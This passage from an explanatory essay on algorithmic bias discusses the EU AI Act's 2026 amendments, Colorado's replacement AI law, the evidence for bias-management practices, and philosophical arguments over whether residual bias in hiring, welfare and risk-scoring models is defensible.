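- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- It records why it needed the data.

The extension to deployers is useful because bias can depend on how an employer uses a tool and who applies, which the vendor may not know. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives this as a reason for the change, and says that preventing discrimination is a substantial public interest. Article 4a permits deployers to use sensitive data when they look for bias, but doesn't require them to look.

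The European Commission had proposed a looser test of necessity for using sensitive data. The Council and the Parliament both insisted on strict necessity, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The EU's data protection bodies had recommended the same, the National Law Review reports. Sensitive data can leak, and a government or employer could use a list of people's ethnicity or illnesses against them.

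The strict conditions could also make bias harder to manage. An office that deletes ethnicity data after correcting a model would need to collect it again to check whether the correction lasts. The ban on access by other parties, read literally, could keep the data from outside auditors, who might then have to rely on totals from the organisation, as the journalists did in Amsterdam.

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to Fazlioglu in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for recruitment, benefits and similar uses. The reason given in the preamble is that delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission had wanted to link the start date to the availability of standards, but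 the Parliament and the Council preferred a fixed date.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market by December 2027 will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A vendor whose hiring tool is on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid the new duties for years by not changing the design significantly. This gives it a reason not to make major improvements, including ones that would reduce bias.

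Until then, providers can use Article 4a to prepare, and ordinary discrimination law still applies. But there is no evidence yet on whether the Act's risk-management duties reduce bias.

### Colorado's reversal

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have made much of the management cycle compulsory. It would have given developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems a duty of care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and required deployers to have a risk-management programme and carry out regular impact assessments. The legislature postponed the law, then replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB26-189, on 14 May 2026.

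The new law focuses on informing individuals. It is due to apply from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit could delay it. Organisations will have to tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them, such as whether to hire them. If the outcome is unfavourable, the organisation must explain the tool's role within 30 days. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate data and have a human reconsider the decision, as far as is commercially reasonable.

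Supporters of the change considered the old law too complicated and expensive. Polis had complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed it in 2024. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, told CBS News in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) that the first had been "pretty aggressive". The AI company xAI sued to block the old law in April 2026, arguing that it violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. The US Justice Department moved to join the case. The equal-protection argument resembles the federal government's objection to disparate impact.

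The digital rights group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that Colorado removed important safety and testing requirements. It also points out that many industries are exempt and that individuals cannot sue under the new law. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

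Because the old law never applied, nobody knows how much it would have cost or how much discrimination it would have prevented. Under the new law, a person can correct false information, but a company does not have to correct a prediction or score. If a model rejects a qualified woman because it learned from prejudiced managers, her file may contain no false information to correct. She could ask for a human review, but she would not learn that the model also rejects most other qualified women, and the law would not require the company to check.

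The rules for the review are fairly strong. The reviewer must have training and the power to change the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and cannot simply defer to the tool. This addresses part of Green's criticism. But the law excludes some fraud-prevention uses, so it may not cover a welfare-fraud model like Smart Check. Colorado's general discrimination laws still apply, and courts will divide liability between developers and deployers according to their share of the fault.

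### Which practices have measured effects?

The evidence for managing bias is uneven. Some practices have reduced a measured gap, while others rest mainly on expert advice.

| Practice | Evidence of an effect on bias |
|---|---|
| Correcting a known gap before use | Large reductions in several tests, including Obermeyer and colleagues' 84% in healthcare |
| Public audits of specific products | Large reductions in errors at three face-analysis companies |
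| Human review | A smaller racial gap in Allegheny County, but poor results in experiments |
| A live pilot before full use | Exposed Smart Check's reversed bias, so the city stopped it |
| Compulsory hiring audits | Unknown, because few employers in New York publish them |
| Monitoring, appeals, impact assessments and a responsible officer | Mostly recommended, with little direct measurement |

Even the positive results establish less than they seem to. For example, neither the healthcare figure nor the Allegheny figure measures how many people received better treatment as a result.

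Schwartz and colleagues describe their recommendations for managing bias as promising, but say that none is a panacea and each has pitfalls. Many of the recommendations come from banking, where regulators have long expected lenders to document and review their financial models. That experience shows the practices are feasible, but not that they reduce bias between groups in hiring or welfare.

A lack of measured effects counts less against monitoring than against most safeguards, because an organisation needs monitoring to know whether its other safeguards are working. But monitoring reduces harm only if somebody acts on the results. A government could test the whole arrangement by introducing it in some randomly chosen welfare offices a year before the rest. If every office also checked some claims at random, the government could compare how often each group faced a needless investigation.

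### Why is there no general limit?

None of these laws and guidelines specifies how large a gap between groups is acceptable. The US four-fifths rule comes closest, but it is only a rule of thumb for hiring. Schwartz and colleagues note that US courts and regulators have no uniform way of measuring unlawful bias. Federal appeals courts disagree on whether a gap must be large enough to matter in practice, or only large enough to rule out chance. That disagreement could decide a case like the earlier example, in which an employer hired 50% of 10,000 men and 47% of 10,000 women.

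Anyone setting a general limit on the gap between groups would have to specify which measure it applied to. Under a five-point limit, COMPAS would pass on the share of flags that were correct, where the gap was four points, but fail on false positive rates, where it was 22.

The same gap can also do more or less harm depending on what happens to the people wrongly flagged. Among 1,000 innocent people in each of two groups, a five-percentage-point difference in false positive rates means 50 more wrong flags in one group. An office might tolerate that for a while if each flag leads only to a letter, but not if each leads to detention.

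It also matters whether the organisation could have avoided the gap. If an equally accurate model with no other drawbacks would remove a two-point gap, that gap is harder to justify than a five-point gap that no known model avoids. This is why less discriminatory alternatives matter under US law. Comparing the gaps by a single number would make the avoidable one look like the lesser problem.

Fixed limits are easy to enforce, and they stop a company from deciding for itself that its product is good enough. Their main drawback is that a company just inside the limit has little reason to improve. Regulators could reduce this problem by setting limits for particular uses and still requiring companies to adopt better alternatives when they find them. Such a rule would need to specify the measure, the groups, the amount of data and what happens after a breach. Schwartz and colleagues recommend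 that organisations settle most of these points in written policies, because otherwise different teams may use measures that nobody can compare. European standards could settle them for hiring tools across the EU. Without such standards, each provider will have to choose its own limit under Article 9 and be ready to defend it.

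## Is it defensible to accept a remainder?

An organisation that manages residual bias is knowingly running a system that still treats some groups unfairly, and writers on fairness disagree about whether this is defensible. Correctors think developers can usually find and repair a model's bias, so leaving it in place needs an excuse. Managers think some of the bias is permanent and want organisations to handle it openly. Structural critics care more about the unequal conditions behind a model's data than about its errors. Sceptics of group measures doubt that unequal error rates are unfair.

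### Is a model easier to repair than a person?

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest argument for correction. It starts from the difficulty of proving that a person discriminated, since people lie about their motives and often don't know them. In a 1978 experiment it cites, someone asked to push in at a photocopier. People agreed 60% of the time when given no reason, 94% when told the person was in a rush, and 93% when told only that the person had "to make copies". A manager who reacts to an applicant this automatically cannot reliably tell a court why.

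A model is easier to examine than a manager because it can be rerun. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the "trainer", the program that learns from data, from the "screener", the program it produces to score applicants. The screener follows mechanically from the outcome the developer chose to predict, the inputs, and the training procedure and data. Any gap between groups must therefore come from one of those choices or from a real difference between the groups. An investigator can change an applicant's sex and see whether the score moves, or repeat the training and check whether the company's version is suspiciously worse than the retrained one.

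Their example of a repair is a firm that predicts which salespeople will sell most, using past sales and managers' ratings. The managers rate men honestly but give every woman the lowest mark. A model that isn't given anyone's sex has to treat everyone's ratings the same way, so it underrates women. A model that is given each person's sex can learn that ratings predict sales for men but not for women, and ignore women's ratings. This works because the managers don't control future sales. If the model were instead trained to predict promotions decided by the same managers, including sex would help it repeat their prejudice. US law may also forbid the repair.

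*Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019) compares the healthcare study described earlier, which Sendhil Mullainathan worked on, with one that sent employers similar résumés under the names Jamal and Brendan. The résumé study found bias on average but could not show that any one firm was at fault, and training people out of implicit bias seems to have a modest effect at best. After the healthcare study, the researchers and the manufacturer each built a prototype without the bias. According to the reprint in Deccan Herald, the researchers offered health systems free help with replacing their algorithms, and many accepted.

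*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) makes the narrower claim, based on cost, that a transparent algorithm might count as a less discriminatory alternative to a group of human decision-makers, or to an opaque algorithm. Lawyers can examine human decision-makers through affidavits, testimony and tests for bias, but this almost certainly costs more than examining a model.

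The main objection is that outsiders can rarely examine a model for bias. The healthcare researchers could compare scores with patients' records, but the plaintiffs suing Workday cannot see the company's own bias tests. Kleinberg and colleagues concede much of this. They say that discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now unless companies have to keep their training data and open it to examination. They also warn that vendors guard their algorithms as intellectual property, and that public agencies that cannot afford updates end up using predictions from outdated data. They propose regulation, and think record-keeping for algorithms is feasible because US law made firms record every transaction in the swaps market after the 2008 financial crisis. Regulation is a good answer where such rules exist. Elsewhere, the argument shows that someone could repair a model but gives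 no assurance that anyone will do so.

### The case for managing bias

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Manage AI Bias Instead of Trying to Eliminate It*, by advisers at the consultancy Oliver Wyman, calls AI "hopelessly and inherently biased". It argues that models learn from historical data, and that deleting race or sex from the data fails because models find proxies. It cites research in which AI identified the race of 93% of patients from anonymised medical images. The article concludes that business leaders should stop claiming they can eliminate bias, and should instead choose a threshold for acceptable fairness and work on reducing harm.

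The article's premise about proxies is sound, but its claim that fairness is "mathematically impossible" goes well beyond the impossibility theorems described earlier.

In *Managing Bias in Human-Annotated Data* (2021), Gianluca Demartini, Kevin Roitero and Stefano Mizzaro raise a different worry, that removing bias can hide reality. They imagine someone searching for pictures of nurses and getting 870 women in the top 1,000 results. If the search engine silently showed equal numbers of men and women instead, that person could believe nursing has no gender imbalance. The researchers would rather the engine displayed the count and let the user choose between the existing results and a balanced set. In a later version of the example, the engine also reports that women make up 89% of the profession.

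Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro (2023), in *Data Bias Management*, add that removing bias requires choices that introduce bias of their own. For example, editors of Wikidata, a public database, could aim to include equal numbers of male and female astronauts, or to include 80% of all the men and 80% of all the women who have been astronauts. Both aims sound fair, but they produce different databases. Demartini and colleagues therefore propose that organisations identify bias, measure it, record its source, show it to users and give them tools to adjust for it.

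Warning users about bias and letting them decide how to respond suits a search engine better than a hiring system. Someone who searches for nurses sees the imbalance and decides what to do about it. In hiring, the recruiter would see the warning, but the applicant would bear the consequences. Demartini and colleagues say that users may benefit from a fairness adjustment in hiring, but the recruiter would still control it.

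Whether a remainder is defensible depends a lot on whose interests count, as an example from Demartini and colleagues shows. Group A makes up 90% of a recommendation service's users and group B 10%. They like different things, and the system cannot tell them apart. If it recommends only what A likes, 90% of recommendations please the person who gets them. If it splits recommendations evenly between the two groups' tastes, only 50% do. Demartini and colleagues consider the even split potentially "extremely harmful", but it also raises the share of group B's recommendations that suit them from none to half.

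The argument that correcting data means choosing who gains and who loses also applies to leaving the data alone. It is therefore a better reason to disclose the choice than to avoid making corrections.

### The case for changing the decision

Suppose 10% of claims in one group contain errors and 20% in another, because the second group has to fill in a confusing form in a second language. A perfect model would flag every claim with an error and no others, so its error rates would be zero in both groups. The second group would still receive repayment demands at twice the rate of the first. No correction to the model could change that, but a clearer form might reduce the errors, and gentler repayment terms might reduce the harm.

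Structural critics think most work on debiasing misses problems of this kind. Ben Green contrasts "formal" fairness, which looks at a decision procedure in isolation, with "substantive" fairness, which also considers the social conditions around it. Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang go further and propose "algorithmic reparation", in which developers would build systems to undo existing harms and abandon any system that cannot be made to serve that purpose.

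Leavy, O'Sullivan and Siapera (2020), in *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, object to the word "bias" because it implies that data about people could be free of it. They want developers to choose data deliberately, picking the representations of race, gender and class that a model should perpetuate, and to involve the people the system could harm. They also point out that repairs can do harm, because collecting more data about an under-represented group can expose it to more surveillance. They quote the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who asks what it means to be "more accurately identifiable, in an unjust set of social relations". Better face recognition for dark-skinned women, for example, can harm them as well as help them if the police are its main users.

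One difficulty with this programme is that somebody has to decide which picture of society a model should perpetuate, and people disagree about that at least as much as they disagree about error rates. Another is that an employer cannot fix the schools its applicants attended. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) makes a related point by analogy with a congestion charge, which reduces traffic but falls hardest on poor drivers. A city could exempt them, but Hedden argues that it would do better to keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners, because one policy need not solve both problems. He accepts that the better policy may be politically impossible, and that there is sometimes good reason to change or abandon even a fair algorithm because of its consequences.

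So the two sides are closer than they appear. Structural critics can also reply that organisations control more than they admit. For example, the Dutch benefits office could not abolish poverty, but the state itself created the system that made people repay a whole year's allowance over a small mistake.

### Do unequal error rates show unfairness?

Hedden's main argument is that they need not. He imagines giving everyone a coin at random, each with a label that states its true chance of landing heads, and then sending people at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads each label, uses it as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It takes no account of the room, and no other method could be expected to predict better. Suppose there are 20 people in each room and the coins land exactly as often as their labels imply:

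| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Land heads (base rate) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads (selection rate) | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads, among those that land tails (false positive rate) | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Predicted tails, among those that land heads (false negative rate) | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
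| Land tails, among those predicted heads (false discovery rate) | 3 of 12 | 4 of 10 |

The base rates are equal, but the selection rate and all three error rates differ because Room B has more coins that are hard to predict. Of the 11 statistical criteria Hedden considers, the algorithm satisfies only calibration. He concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness, because a perfectly fair algorithm violates them all.

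Enforcing equality here would be perverse. No rule can predict room B's coins as well as room A's, so the only way to equalise both error rates is to predict room A's less accurately. To match room B's rates, the algorithm would have to predict tails for about four of the 12 people with 0.75 coins and heads for about two of the eight with 0.125 coins. Mistakes in room A would double from four to eight, with no benefit to anyone in room B.

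Hedden acknowledges that his example has limits, since rooms have no history of oppression and do not influence how coins land. He also allows that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, for example by suggesting that an algorithm relies on proxies. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises the reply that morally distinct kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. One difference is that a coin's label describes that coin, whereas a defendant's score mostly describes how other people with similar files behaved.

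Loi, Herlitz and Heidari argue that a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes have different statistical prospects of benefit or harm. On this principle, the disagreement is about which features justify the outcome. Suppose people have to pay money when their coins are predicted to land heads. If the label justifies the payment, the rule is fair, because people with the same label face the same prospects in both rooms. If only actually landing heads justifies it, the rule is unfair, because people whose coins land tails have a 30% chance of paying in room A and a 40% chance in room B. Hedden's example supports the first view, but it seems much less natural to say that a defendant deserves detention because their file indicates a high risk.

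Some statisticians defend accepting a remainder on the grounds that trying to remove it can do harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel's *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) recommends estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying the same cutoff to everyone. A longer version (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) concludes that popular fairness constraints can leave the groups they were meant to protect worse off.

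Its example is screening for diabetes. If early treatment is worth 50 times the cost of a test, doctors should test everyone with at least a 2% risk. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in one group have a 4% risk, 200 of 1,000 in another do, and everyone else has a 1% risk. Doctors following this rule would test 49% of the people without diabetes in the first group and 20% in the second. Equalising these false positive rates by testing fewer people would harm the first group, which has more diabetes, because doctors would have to turn away about 300 of its high-risk members and would miss about 12 cases.

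Ignoring a protected characteristic can do similar damage. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that women generally pose a lower risk of violence than men with comparable records, which is why Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for each sex. Suppose the true risks are 10% for women and 20% for men, and 80% of defendants are men. A model that ignores sex gives everybody 18%, so a cutoff of 15% would detain all the women even though their true risk is below it. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds that such a score gives decision-makers an incentive to discriminate. A judge who knew that 18% meant 10% for a woman would have reason to treat women's scores differently.

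These arguments against mechanical equality are strong, but they depend on accurate estimates of risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that arrest data can overstate the risk of minorities and that there is "no easy solution". They note that developers often predict violent offences instead, because those records seem less distorted. They also show that calibration is a weak safeguard. A bank could score people by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income. If default rates within each neighbourhood were the same for all races, the scores would be calibrated, but the bank could still use them to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in risky areas.

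### Is it enough to be better than people?

Defenders of an imperfect model eventually compare it with the human decisions it would replace. Mullainathan told Communications of the ACM that people should worry about biased algorithms, but should worry even more about the current state of human decision-making. The bail study supports this, and someone whom a prejudiced official would have detained has little reason to prefer the official to the model. But better decisions on average are not always enough to justify accepting the bias that remains.

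One reason is that a shared model can repeat the same errors across many employers. Suppose ten employers each rely on their own managers, who wrongly reject 40% of qualified women, independently of one another. A qualified woman who applied to all ten would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being rejected everywhere. Now suppose all ten buy the same model, which wrongly rejects only 20% of qualified women but always the same ones. The error rate has halved, but one in five qualified women can no longer get any of these jobs. Real managers share prejudices, and employers can configure software differently, so the contrast would be less extreme in practice. The problem also matters less for a welfare office, which makes only one decision on each claim. Still, auditing one employer at a time would miss it.

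Whether a remainder is defensible also depends on who bears the errors. Imagine 900 innocent people in one group and 100 in another. Caseworkers wrongly flag 10% of each group, or 100 people in total. A model wrongly flags 4% of the larger group and 14% of the smaller one, or 50 people in total. The total has halved, but members of the smaller group are now more likely to face a needless investigation. Birhane (2021) argues in *Automating Ambiguity* that people at the margins of society are usually harmed most when algorithmic systems fail, while the companies and universities that build them benefit most.

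An organisation could accept some remaining bias on the condition that no group does worse than before. This is a reasonable minimum, but it is too low a standard where the old process was very unfair, since a slightly less prejudiced model would pass. The comparison should also include the best available alternative, which might be a different model, better-trained staff or random checks. If models are as easy to repair as the correctors argue, the fact that a model is less biased than a person does little to justify leaving it unrepaired.

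### Does calling bias inevitable excuse it?

Some bias will remain in any model, but we can't infer from that how much of a particular model's bias is unavoidable. Suppose a hiring model has an unfair gap of eight percentage points, and the company could remove three of them by replacing a bad label at little cost. Then at most five points are unavoidable. If the company calls all eight "residual" on the grounds that every model has some bias, it is excusing bias it could remove.

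Among those who favor managing bias, MIT Sloan Management Review tells companies to remediate it, and Demartini and colleagues want companies to publish it. But a vendor who would rather not look for bias can use a phrase such as "hopelessly and inherently biased" as an excuse. The records that Kleinberg and colleagues want companies to keep would let outsiders test that excuse. An outsider with the training data could try to build an equally good model with a smaller gap between groups. A failed attempt would not prove the gap unavoidable, but it would be much better evidence than the vendor's word.

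Optimism about fixing a system can also become an excuse to keep working on it. The manager of Amsterdam's Smart Check project wanted another year to refine the system after its pilot had failed to show a benefit. Developers can nearly always propose one more correction, and if a system stays in use while they try it, the people it misjudges bear the consequences.

### Facts, values and the word "bias"

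Some of the dispute is only about what "bias" means, as the example of the 870 female nurses shows. Demartini and colleagues call the search results biased because they are unbalanced, even though they match the share of women in the profession. Hedden argues that accurate predictions need not be unfair, even if they are unbalanced. Kleinberg and colleagues would separate any error the developer introduced from inequality in the world, and treat addressing that inequality as a different task. Leavy and colleagues doubt this distinction because they think no description of people is neutral. The claim that bias is inevitable is plainly true if it means that data reflect an unequal world, but much less obviously true if it means that developers cannot avoid making that inequality worse.

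Other disagreements are about facts. The sceptics' case against group measures depends on reliable labels, and the correctors' case depends on companies opening their models to inspection. Each condition holds in some settings but not in others, so the same person could reasonably side with the sceptics on diabetes and against them on drug arrests.

People's views of what is fair also depend on what they think caused a gap. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate hypothetical models for detecting cancer in two racial groups. Participants preferred equal accuracy when separate models for each group were equally accurate, or when they had no such information. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants often thought it fairer for the final model to preserve the difference. In one question, however, the options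 included 88% accuracy for both groups, or 88% for one and 78% for the other. Preserving that difference would make one group worse off without helping anyone. No survey could settle what is fair, and this one is also weak evidence of what the public thinks because its participants came largely from a university and from data science groups.

Better evidence would not settle the disagreement about values, which is over whether an accurate score may add to a disadvantage that a person did nothing to deserve, and who should bear the burden of preventing it. Some complaints do not depend on how other people were treated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that the literature includes these non-comparative complaints, which some would describe as matters of justice instead of fairness. A Dutch parent who had to repay a year's allowance because of a missing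 receipt had such a complaint, and would still have had it if the office had treated every nationality the same way.
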